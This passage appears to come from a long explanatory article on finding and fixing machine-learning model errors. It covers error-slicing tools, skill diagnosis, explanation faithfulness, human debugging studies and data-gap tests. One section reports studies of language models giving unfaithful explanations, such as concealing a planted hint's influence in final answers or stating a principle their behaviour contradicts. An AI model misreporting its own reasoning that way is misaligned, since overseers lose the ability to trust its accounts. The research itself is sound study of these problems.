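| algebra or geometry | 72% and 68% | 0.2096 | 0.0004 |

TIDE would choose the length of the calculation. When it compares several models, it also favors divisions that widen the gaps between their average scores and penalizes divisions that leave one group very small.

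Chen and colleagues tested five models on four benchmarks. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the weak groups that TIDE found were further below the model's overall accuracy than those found by TextDiff, QualEval, EvalTree or SkillVerse, which groups written critiques of the model's answers. In the most informative test, they kept the language model's proposed ways to sort questions but chose among them at random. The weak groups were only 1.53 percentage points below overall accuracy, compared with 13.59 for the full method. Language models easily produce sensible proposals, and most of the diagnostic value came from checking these against the results.

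Even a well-chosen group shows where a model fails but not why. A model may get long calculations wrong because it makes arithmetic errors, misreads the question or picks the wrong method, and each cause would need different training examples. TIDE also stops dividing a group when every model fails nearly all of it, because the results no longer vary, even though the failures may have several causes.

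Sometimes an apparent gap comes from faulty grading. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models on a group of questions about "inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication". Many of these questions were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. The gap came from wrong labels, and training GPT-4 to win those votes would have made it worse.

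### How many errors make a pattern

A group of questions can look weak by chance. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time overall but gets only 13 of 20 questions right in one group, or 65%. The 95% confidence interval for that accuracy runs from about 41% to 85%, so the group may not be weak. If the model gets 130 of 200 right, its accuracy is still 65%, but the upper limit falls to about 72%. TIDE reports a weakness only if the upper limit for the group is below the model's overall accuracy.

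The risk grows with the number of groups. If a developer tests 100 groups at the 5% level, an average of up to five could look weak even if the model performs exactly at the threshold on all of them. Zeng and colleagues do not correct for this and leave users to allow for it when choosing the threshold.

One of Chen and colleagues' comparisons shows why the size of a group matters. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 differ by only one point overall on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, but on anatomy they score 61.9% and 81.0%. These percentages are consistent with 13 and 17 correct answers out of 21, or 65 and 85 out of 105. The difference would be convincing with 105 questions, but with 21 it would be only four questions. Even if the models disagreed on no others, two equally able models would show a split that one-sided one time in eight by chance. Anatomy was also the largest of many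 differences, which makes it the most likely to be partly due to luck.

Testing on new questions is a better check, because a real weakness should appear there too. Chen and colleagues built each tree from 1,500 questions and tested it on another 1,500. The ranking of weak groups was similar in both halves, with correlations between 0.70 and 1.00. EvalTree found a large weakness in DeepSeek-V3.2 on MMLU-Pro, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.10. Chen and colleagues also used trees from MMLU-Pro to sort questions from MMLU, an older benchmark, and trees from MMLU to sort questions from MMLU-Pro. Every model still did worse on the predicted weak groups, by between 1.6 and 11.7 points.

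### Inferring missing skills from right and wrong answers

Many questions need several skills, so a wrong answer does not show which skill is missing. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) address this problem with a statistical method from educational testing. Their system, KITE, uses the method to decide which training questions a language model should generate for itself.

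The method, called DINA, assumes that a test-taker either has or lacks each skill and that a question requires all the skills listed for it. The *slip* rate is the probability that someone with all the required skills answers incorrectly, and the *guess* rate is the probability that someone who lacks at least one answers correctly. KITE sets both rates to 0.1.

Suppose three questions require only one skill, and a model gets one right and two wrong. Before we see the answers, the chance that it has the skill is 0.5.

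- If it has the skill, the probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009.
- If it lacks the skill, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081.

The two possibilities were equally likely at the start, so the probability that the model has the skill is now 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.081) = 0.1. This is below KITE's cutoff of 0.30, so the skill counts as weak. KITE writes a short description of each weak skill and asks the model to write new questions about it.

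For questions that require only one skill, this does little more than count right and wrong answers. Each right answer multiplies the odds of mastery by nine, and each wrong answer divides them by nine. A model with 10 right and 12 wrong answers gets a mastery probability of about 0.01, although it was right 45% of the time. Luo and colleagues treat the scores as a rough guide for generating questions, not as calibrated measurements.

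DINA is more useful when questions share skills. Suppose a model is right on a question about fractions and wrong on one that needs both fractions and time zones. With the same starting assumptions, DINA gives a probability of 0.83 that the model has mastered fractions and 0.17 that it has mastered time zones. A simple tally would count the wrong answer equally against both skills. These estimates depend on the list of skills for each question, which a language model writes and no expert has validated.

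Luo and colleagues first used DINA to examine Llama-3-8B, a small language model, after training it on questions it had generated. Some strong skills had improved, while weak ones such as algebra had become weaker. KITE is meant to prevent this. In each round, the model writes 2,000 questions aimed at its weak skills. KITE keeps 500 on which the model's repeated answers disagree moderately, and a stronger model checks the answers used for training.

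After five rounds, KITE had the highest average score on four benchmarks for each of five small models, leading the next-best method by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points. Llama-3-8B averaged 43.5% before any of this training, 45.2% with the full method, and 43.2% with the method minus its descriptions of weak skills. More than half of the gap between the last two scores came from one benchmark of school arithmetic.

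These results suggest that the descriptions help, but they do not show that the diagnosis was correct. Any varied list of skills might have kept the model from repeating the same easy questions, and a run with randomly chosen skills would test this. Diagnosis also achieved little by itself. An earlier method that generates questions from a similar diagnosis but does not filter them by disagreement averaged 44.6% on Llama-3-8B, the same as training on human-written examples alone.

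### Plausible and faithful explanations

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) distinguishes *faithful* explanations, which accurately reflect how a model reached its decision, from *plausible* ones, which merely sound reasonable to people. Claude's account of carrying the 1 was plausible but not faithful.

The difference matters most for language models, which can write a convincing reason for almost any answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) tests whether models acknowledge using hints that researchers have placed in a question. In its tests, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning traces (the text it produces before answering) but in none of its final answers, so a developer who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence.

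Faithfulness is hard to measure. Two ways of scoring the outputs in *Lie to Me* put overall faithfulness at 69.7% and 82.6%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that tests of faithfulness rely on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions across tasks and models. *What Would Falsify It?* argues that when a model's explanation leaves out a known cause, the text alone cannot show whether the model ignored that cause while writing the explanation or used it without naming it.

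### Predicting what the model will do next

One practical test is whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behavior on a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 language models short descriptions of patients, employees and others, and asked for a yes/no judgment and an explanation. Five other models then guessed how the first would judge a similar case that differed in at most two recorded properties. They guessed once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

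gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, for example, the gain is 0.04 / 0.20, or 20%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks.

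But some explanations were badly misleading. In about 7% of cases for the leading models and up to 15% for the smallest, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It chose not to steer and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered into the men.

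In another test, from *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), ten models classified a text, made a small edit meant to reverse their own classification, and then classified the edited text. If the answer does not change, the model has misjudged what its answer depended on. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

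Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to identify its main reasons before making the edit. The edits then more closely matched the evidence that people had marked as important, but they reversed the answer less often. This made the explanations more plausible but less faithful, so agreement with human reasoning is a poor test of whether an explanation is true.

### Changing the feature that the explanation names

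Developers can test an explanation most directly by changing the supposed cause and running the model again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that does this for unexpected behavior in ordinary use. One language model searches another's responses for odd behavior, proposes causes, and runs 5 to 15 experiments in which it edits the prompt.

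Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from zero up to, but not including, its first input, then adds its second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got this range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, for example by giving it as 2 to 9. When CHIVE changed the names "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma was relying on what the names suggested instead of following the arithmetic. A developer could use this explanation to write training examples with misleading names. It is much more useful for that than a description like "mistakes about random numbers".

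The repeated responses are essential because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, a language model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same prompt twice, so a single changed answer proves little. CHIVE's experiments show only what affects the model's behavior, not how its internal computation works, but that is often enough for choosing training examples. An investigation costs about $1 to $2 with a leading model, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one.

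Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that translate a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, into readable descriptions. They asked a language model to predict whether a given edit would change another model's behavior, either from the conversation alone or with the help of one of the tools. None of the tools improved the predictions, although all three had helped to uncover behavior that researchers had deliberately trained into models. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior but almost never connected them. When an edit did change the behavior, one tool's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

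## How well people find faults from explanations

Even an accurate explanation of a learned rule leads to a repair only if someone notices what is wrong with the rule and makes a correction the model can use. Researchers have tested how well people do this, usually by comparing those who see explanations with those who do not, and the results vary widely.

### Correcting a classifier through its word weights

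Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues reported an early success in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015). They built EluciDebug, a program that looks like an email reader and sorts messages into hockey and baseball folders. They gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible. The program started with five labeled messages on each topic, and 1,185 unlabeled ones were available.

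The 37 people in the control group could only label messages. The other 40 could also see why the program sorted each message as it did, along with a bar chart of the words it used and how strongly each counted toward either topic. They could add or remove words, or drag the bars up and down.

Dragging a bar changed the classifier directly. EluciDebug uses naive Bayes, a simple method that estimates how likely each word is within each topic:

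P(word | topic) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is how often the word appears in the topic's labeled messages, p is a number of imaginary extra appearances (normally 1), and the sums cover every word the classifier uses. Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which appear 90 times in total in the hockey messages, and "goalie" accounts for two of those appearances. The probability of "goalie" is (1 + 2) / (10 + 90), or 0.03. If a user drags the bar for "goalie" up until its p is 4, the probability becomes 6/103, or about 0.06. More labeled messages would increase F and gradually weaken the effect of this change, so EluciDebug raises p in proportion.

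Kulesza and colleagues measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier raises false alarms or misses cases. The group with explanations reached an average of 0.85, against 0.77 for the control group. They labeled 47 messages each instead of 182, and each of their actions improved the classifier about twice as much. The design does not show how much of the improvement came from seeing the explanations and how much from being able to edit the words.

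The group with explanations scored 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how the classifier worked, against 10.4 for the control group. Most of the difference came from words that the classifier relied on even though they had no obvious link to a topic. But the group with explanations could consult a word chart during the test, so their score partly measures how well they could read the chart.

The advantage in F1 depended on limiting the control group's classifiers to ten words at a time, which Kulesza and colleagues did to keep the explanations readable. When they retrained everyone's classifiers on the labels alone, using every word in the labeled messages, the control group's average rose to 0.94 and the other group's to 0.87. That group's 47 labels and a full vocabulary therefore did slightly better than their own edited word lists.

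Explanations were most useful when labels were scarce. After the same number of actions, the control group never did better than the group that saw explanations. But people in the control group labeled a message about every ten seconds, and at that speed, labeling more messages worked better than reading explanations.

### Faults that nobody has pointed out

EluciDebug's users knew they were looking for unhelpful words. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied people who had no such hint. The researchers trained image classifiers to rely on a *spurious reason*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not why the label is correct. To do this, they added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of a single class. They counted a model as faulty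 if adding the feature to pictures of other classes switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time.

In the user study, 200 people judged dog-breed classifiers, and about half had trained a machine learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about possible spurious reasons but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

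| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map of important pixels | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who were warned and saw concept scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores made people more hesitant, lowering the model's rating from 4 to a neutral 3. But that rating would not stop anyone from releasing the model or show them what to repair.

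All three kinds of explanation depend on someone already suspecting the right fault. Concept scores cover only concepts for which someone has collected example pictures, so a person who has not thought of the tag will not test for it. Heat maps and lists of influential training pictures can reveal the tag only when someone applies them to a picture that contains it.

Some faults are hard to see even for a person who suspects them. Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps for faulty dog-breed models with the true location of the planted feature, which was either a tag or a blur. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the scores were 0.71 to 0.88 for the tag and 0.29 to 0.35 for the blur. Heat maps also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not rely on it, so a user who sees a highlighted tag still has to remove it and run the model again to check whether it matters.

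*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations of this kind may reveal unknown spurious reasons after all, and proposes a way to score explanation methods. A method could score well because its output differs between sound and faulty models, even if people reading that output miss the difference.

### Rules that improve human performance

Readable rules should be an easier case. In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie distinguished three levels of machine learning, which provide a standard for testing whether such rules help. A *weak* learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A *strong* learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read. An *ultra-strong* learner teaches people its rule well enough that they outperform people who studied only the training data.

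Later researchers wrote the ultra-strong criterion as a difference between two groups:

effect = (average score after studying the learned rule) − (average score after studying the examples)

The effect must exceed zero by more than chance would explain. This comparison is demanding because people can often work out a rule from the examples alone.

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reported the first experiment to meet the criterion. They disguised the grandparent relation as a rule about invented chemicals, and a program learned the rule from examples. The participants were 43 students who knew Prolog. Of the 22 who first tried to find the rule themselves, only one succeeded. The other 21 scored an average of 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases, and 5.24 after they saw the program's rule. Practice might explain part of that rise, but the 21 students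 who saw the rule from the start averaged 4.33.

This experiment tested whether people can apply a correct rule, which is easier than finding the fault in a wrong one. An earlier experiment in the same paper is closer to debugging. In it, 78 students read rules for four family relations, each under the meaningless name "p", and tried to identify each relation. Students who named the ancestor relation correctly scored 5.75 out of 7 on questions about it, while those who named it wrongly scored 3.08. The second group could read every condition in the rule but often did not know what the rule meant, which would make it hard to notice a missing condition.

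Two later experiments, on game playing in 2021 and on discovering algorithms in 2023, also met the criterion. Both turned the rules into English using templates that experts had written by hand. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate this step with LENS, a system in which language models explain the learned rules.

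The rules in their trial describe how to find the one faulty component in an electrical circuit. The best test is the one that divides the suspects most evenly, which is also the idea behind Shapiro's divide-and-query strategy. If a test puts a share p of the suspects in the smaller group, its expected information is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four scores 1, a two-six split scores 0.81, and a one-seven split scores 0.54. Ai and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the best available test always got 1.

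The trial included 150 people recruited online, and the analysis covered 144 of them. Everyone practiced on circuits and received feedback on their answers. Of these, 40 people received no other help, 62 also read explanations from LENS, and 42 also read short explanations by experts. Everyone then chose tests for 15 new problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searches through ordered lists. The three groups did not differ significantly on any kind of problem (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). The trial could have missed a small benefit, since two of the groups had only about 40 members.

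Before the trial, Ai and colleagues had language models rate the quality of explanations. The models rated LENS explanations above the handwritten templates from the game and algorithm experiments, although the templates had helped people and the LENS explanations did not. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated the explanations in the trial, and much stronger models are now available. But a stronger model would not necessarily teach people better, because experts had already checked the trial's explanations for technical errors.

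### Whether the order of errors matters

People who correct many explanations in a row may also judge each one in light of the earlier ones. If a model does well at first, they may stop checking it carefully, and if it starts badly, they may reject good explanations later. In a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues, people who first saw correct answers relied on the system too much and made more mistakes. However, participants chose which cases to inspect and could not correct anything.

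*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger experiments, with 713 participants in total, in which people did make corrections. Each participant saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly marked what had led a classifier to detect a face, and had six seconds to confirm or move the box. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could control when it was wrong.

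In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 photographs. Halfway through, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80% for one group and fell from 80% to 40% for another, while it stayed at 60% for the third. People's final boxes covered almost the same share of the face in all three groups, averaging 76%, 76% and 75%.

When the model's box was wrong and the photograph was difficult, the final boxes of people who had seen most of the errors early overlapped the model's box by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Seeing errors early seems to have made people slightly less willing to follow the model. Difficulty mattered far more, since people covered 88% of the face in easy photographs and 62% in difficult ones.

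The second experiment had 354 participants and two sessions, with a simulated model update in between. Only the first session differed between the three groups. In the second session, all three groups covered 78% of the face on average. For wrong boxes, the averages were 68% in the group where the model had seemed to get better, 69% where it had seemed to stay the same and 70% where it had seemed to get worse.

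Order therefore matters little for this kind of correction, at least where anyone can recognize the right answer. The experiments had no model to retrain, so they cannot show whether the corrections would have repaired one.

### Teaching people where a language model fails

An explanation can also describe a whole group of errors, for example "the model is unreliable on elementary mathematics". In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues generated such descriptions automatically and taught them to people, who then answered questions from the MMLU benchmark with help from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The teaching did not make their answers more accurate. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

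One possible reason was that the model's errors had no pattern worth teaching. Stringham and colleagues used two measures to check this:

- *coverage* = errors in the group / all the model's errors
- *error ratio* = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

If a model makes 100 errors in total, a group with 20 errors and 30 correct answers has a coverage of 20% and an error ratio of 0.67. Stringham and colleagues treated a ratio of at least 0.5 as worth teaching. On MathCAMPS, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such groups, which covered 37.6% of its errors, while the stronger GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. This comparison suggests that such groups may become harder to find as models improve.

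Another possible reason was the measure of success, since a person may correctly expect the model to fail on a question and still not know the answer. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked people whether they would use the model for each question, and checked whether their choices matched where the model succeeded and failed. Predicting failures is the more relevant skill for someone choosing new training examples, who doesn't need to be able to answer every question.

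Their 20 participants, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends, judged the same 20 questions before and after learning the 2023 descriptions. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was 0.88 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect. But the study had no control group, and seeing the questions a second time may have helped. Accuracy also rose from 0% to 63% on questions listed as matching none of the taught failure patterns, so the patterns may not explain the whole gain.

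The teaching raised accuracy from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but lowered it from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues found that people had apparently matched some questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply. If developers made the same mistake, they would collect training examples for the wrong weakness.

### Why some explanations helped

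The length of an explanation probably matters. In an exploratory analysis of the LENS trial, Ai and colleagues looked separately at the 56 people who had done best on their first problem. On circuits, those who read the short expert explanations beat those who practiced without explanations by 1.08 standard deviations and those who read the LENS explanations by 0.97. These differences are large, but they come from one of several ways of dividing the participants. They fit an earlier study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who showed people all the internal workings of a simple model. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that this made people worse at detecting the model's flaws, probably because there was too much information.

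Expertise has a less consistent effect. Short explanations seemed to help the stronger beginners in the LENS trial, but Stringham and colleagues found larger gains among people without graduate training in computer science (20 percentage points, compared with 11 for those with it). Knowing the subject may matter more than knowing about machine learning. Kulesza and colleagues' novices could tell which words related to hockey, while many of Adebayo and colleagues' participants had experience with machine learning, which did not ensure that they found the fault.

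A fault is also easier to find if people already have an idea of what might be wrong. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe a debugging tool that worked better on gender bias in an abusive language detector than on a subtler problem, in which a classifier trained on reviews of one type of product was used on reviews of another. Most people know to look for gender bias, but they may not think to check whether words of praise for one product mean the same for another.

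Finally, people need a way to act on what they notice. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni review research showing that people are most frustrated when they see explanations but can't respond to them. But people tend to correct only the few features that surprise them most, and they are poor at choosing exact weights. A change that fixes one prediction can also make the model worse overall. EluciDebug dealt with some of these problems by immediately showing how each change affected the other messages and by letting users undo it.

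## Deciding what is missing

Knowing why a model made an error isn't enough to decide how to fix it, because different gaps can produce the same wrong reason. In the invented bird example, adding more flightless birds made the rule worse because the model was missing an attribute, not more examples. A few tests can often narrow the choice of repair before anyone attempts one.

### Six gaps and how to test for them

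| Gap | Sign in the explanation | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of a kind | The reason works for common cases but not for this kind | Add a few correct examples, retrain, and try new cases of the same kind | Collect or write more of them |
| Missing attribute | The same reason fits cases with different right answers | Look for cases with identical records and different correct labels | Record a new attribute for every case |
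| Missing rule or fact | A step in the reasoning is absent or false | Supply the rule or fact along with the case | Add it to the background knowledge or training text |
| Wrong label or value | The reason looks sound, or an odd pattern appears at one recorded value | Check the original record, or ask an expert who hasn't seen the model's answer | Correct the data |
| Spurious reason | The answer depends on a feature that an expert considers irrelevant | Change only that feature, and try cases where it points to the wrong label | Add counterexamples, or edit the model |
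| Limit of the model | The errors continue although the data contain what is needed | Train on many similar cases, and give another kind of model the same information | Change the model |

These signs are useful only if the explanation is accurate. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) warns that it is extremely hard to tell whether a surprising explanation comes from a fault in the model or a weakness in the explanation method. For a neural network, the first step is therefore to test the explanation by changing the feature it names.

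Checking the label should come next, because it is quick and a wrong label can distort the results of every other test. In one medical project, a physician found label errors while explaining individual cases. Supplying a missing fact is also quick, since it only requires running the model again. Tests that require retraining can wait until the quicker ones have proved inconclusive.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a language model never stored from facts that it stored but cannot recall. More training data or a larger model may help with the first problem, but the second calls for better recall. If a model gets an answer right only when it reasons first, it may have recalled a stored fact or worked the answer out from other facts. ProDa, a system that generates training data for language models, draws a related distinction between gaps in concepts and deficits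 in reasoning.

### Whether more of the same data would help

Developers can estimate the value of more data without explaining any errors. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a model's average error into three parts:

- *Variance* comes from the particular training examples the model happened to receive. More examples reduce it.
- *Noise* is the error that even the best possible model would make with the recorded attributes. Reducing it usually takes new attributes.
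- *Bias* comes from a model that cannot fit the pattern well. Reducing it takes a different model.

To estimate how much of the error more data would remove, they train the model on larger and larger samples and fit a *learning curve*:

error(n) = αn^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training examples, α and β describe how quickly the error falls, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose α is 2, β is 0.5 and δ is 0.10. Going from 100 examples to 400 cuts the error from 30% to 20%, but going from 10,000 to 40,000 cuts it only from 12% to 11%. The remaining 10% is a mixture of noise and bias, so the curve can't show whether to look for a new attribute or a new model.

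Chen, Johansson and Sontag tried this on 32,561 census records, using a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The model failed to identify 44.8% of the women who earned that much and 38.8% of the men. As the training set grew from 1,000 records to 10,000, the gap between women and men shrank by 40%. The fitted curves suggested that a gap of about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited records.

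They then looked for groups in which the gap was unusually large. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women but only 15.7% of the high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54.3% of the high-earning women and 46.1% of the high-earning men. The recorded attributes may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, more detailed job categories might help. Chen, Johansson and Sontag did not try adding them, but their search suggested where to look for a missing attribute.

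A learning curve predicts only the effect of more data from the same source. If that source leaves out the cases that matter, the training and test data will both lack them, and the curve can still look reassuring.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known case of this problem. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One model, a rule learner, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

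The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor. But according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, when the researchers asked them about the rule that asthma lowered risk, they thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Patients with both asthma and pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The model had learned the risk after intensive care, but the hospitals needed to know the risk for someone they might send home.

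More records of the same kind would have strengthened the rule. Suppose 11% of all pneumonia patients die, compared with 5% of those with asthma. With records of 100 asthma patients, the 95% confidence interval for their death rate runs from about 2% to 11%, so the difference might be due to chance. With 10,000 records, it runs from 4.6% to 5.4%, and the data strongly support the rule. A test on held-out patients wouldn't expose the problem, because those patients received the same care.

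The records lacked an attribute for treatment, but adding one might not have been enough. If almost every patient with asthma received intensive care, the data contain almost no examples of what happens without it. Collecting such examples would mean withholding treatment from people at high risk, and Caruana (2017) notes that collecting the correct data would be unethical. The missing knowledge therefore had to come from doctors.

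With a readable model, the researchers could use that knowledge directly. They could delete the rule from the rule set, or change the weight on asthma in a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted attributes. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues used a more flexible model that adds up a separate curve for each attribute, plus terms for some pairs of attributes:

log odds of death = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

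Suppose the other terms put a patient's log odds of death at −2.2, a 10% risk. An asthma term of −0.3 lowers the predicted risk to 7.6%. Setting that term to zero brings the risk back to 10%, and changing it to +0.5 raises the risk to 15%. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not bias the model's overall predictions. A doctor would have to judge whether +0.5 is the right value, because that cannot be determined from the data.

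The researchers also considered three ways to repair a neural network. They could retrain it without the asthma patients, but it would then have no evidence about them. They could remove the asthma attribute, although related attributes such as wheezing might take over some of its effect. Or they could label every asthma patient as a death, which would confuse intensive treatment with dying.

They decided against using the neural network. On one dataset, it ranked a patient who died above one who survived in 86% of comparisons, compared with 77% for logistic regression. But the network had presumably learned the same asthma pattern as the rule learner, along with others that nobody could see. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive care.

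The readable model of 2015 revealed more patterns to investigate. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients received earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape, which led Caruana and colleagues to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently treated every rate in that range as normal and entered it as 0. The model was also slightly more accurate than the less readable methods tested on the same data.

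### Scarce examples or a limited model

When a language model fails on something rare, its training text may contain too few examples, or the model may be unable to learn the pattern. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) tested these possibilities by adding examples of one grammatical construction at a time.

Researchers trained GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They then tested it on BLiMP, a benchmark that pairs each grammatical sentence with a slightly different ungrammatical one. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-2 Small scored below 50% on nine of the benchmark's 67 constructions.

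For each of the nine constructions, Renduchintala and Bhatia trained a new model from scratch, replacing 1% of the web text with synthetic text. Another language model wrote this text in many genres, working the construction into ordinary documents. Only about 3,000 sentences in each training set were deliberate examples of the construction. They also trained a control model with the same amount of synthetic text, but this text didn't target any construction.

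Eight of the nine constructions improved, by 12 to 49 percentage points. Six of these rose above 50%, while two stayed below it. The ninth fell from 49% to 46%. The table shows four of the nine, each with an invented example of a grammatical sentence.

| Example of the construction | Web text only | Untargeted synthetic text | Text aimed at one of the other eight | Text aimed at this construction |
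|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the guests who Ann invited have ever complained. | 20.9% | 17.0% | 26.1–45.4% | 69.4% |
| It's herself that Ann blamed. | 37.2% | 44.7% | 28.1–50.8% | 78.9% |
| Who did Ann's touring Spain upset? | 40.4% | 31.3% | 36.1–49.5% | 52.2% |
| The woman who met the boys blamed herself. | 49.0% | 50.4% | 44.9–51.9% | 46.0% |

The fourth column shows that text aimed at other constructions raised the score for the "only" sentences to as much as 45.4%, so some of the improvement to 69.4% may not have come from examples of that construction. For the question about Spain, the targeted text did less than three points better than the best text aimed at something else. Still, each of the eight constructions that improved scored highest with the text aimed at it, which is strong evidence that the specific examples mattered.

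The experiment also shows that targeted examples can work better than much more ordinary data. Renduchintala and Bhatia report results for four of the nine constructions after training on 10 billion tokens of web text, a hundred times as much. The score for the "only" sentences rose to 57.8%, but the other three changed by about four points or less. Training on the small set with 1% targeted text gave higher scores on all four. A flat learning curve therefore doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit, because ordinary text may contain too few useful examples.

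The construction that failed to improve is harder to interpret. In "The woman who met the boys blamed herself", the model has to connect "herself" to the distant word "woman" and ignore the nearby "boys". Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest that this may require many more examples. They tried 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% synthetic text, and none raised the score above 50%. This could reflect a limit of the model, but the result does not establish one because they did not try larger amounts or another kind of model.

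*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) provides stronger evidence of a limit on embedding models, which represent each document and search query as a list of numbers, called a vector, and return the documents whose vectors best match the query's. The researchers proved that vectors of a given length can't reliably pick out every possible combination of documents. They then tested models on simple queries such as "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?", each with two correct documents out of 50,000.

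The embedding models did very badly, possibly because the queries were unlike their training data. To test this, the researchers trained one model on similar examples, but it still found only 2.8% of the correct documents in its top ten results, up from near zero. The model did learn the test queries when trained on them directly, so the training procedure worked. On a smaller version of the test with 46 documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all the documents together, answered all 1,000 queries correctly, while the best embedding models found fewer than 60% of the correct documents in their top two results.

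These comparisons make unfamiliar data an unlikely cause and show that the documents contained enough information. But the proof alone does not explain every failure. Vectors of only 12 numbers can, in principle, handle the 46-document version, and the models' vectors were much longer, so some other weakness of these models must have contributed.

### What practitioners suspect

Developers often start by guessing what is missing. For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning outside universities, then surveyed 31 developers. They wanted to know how people might use *training data attribution*, which traces a model's behavior back to its training examples. None of the ten interviewees had heard of it.

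Five of the interviewees mentioned missing entries or labels in their data, and two mentioned wrong labels. Others mentioned outdated records, measurements in the wrong units, and differences between the training data and the cases the model later received. Several said they would respond to errors by collecting more data.

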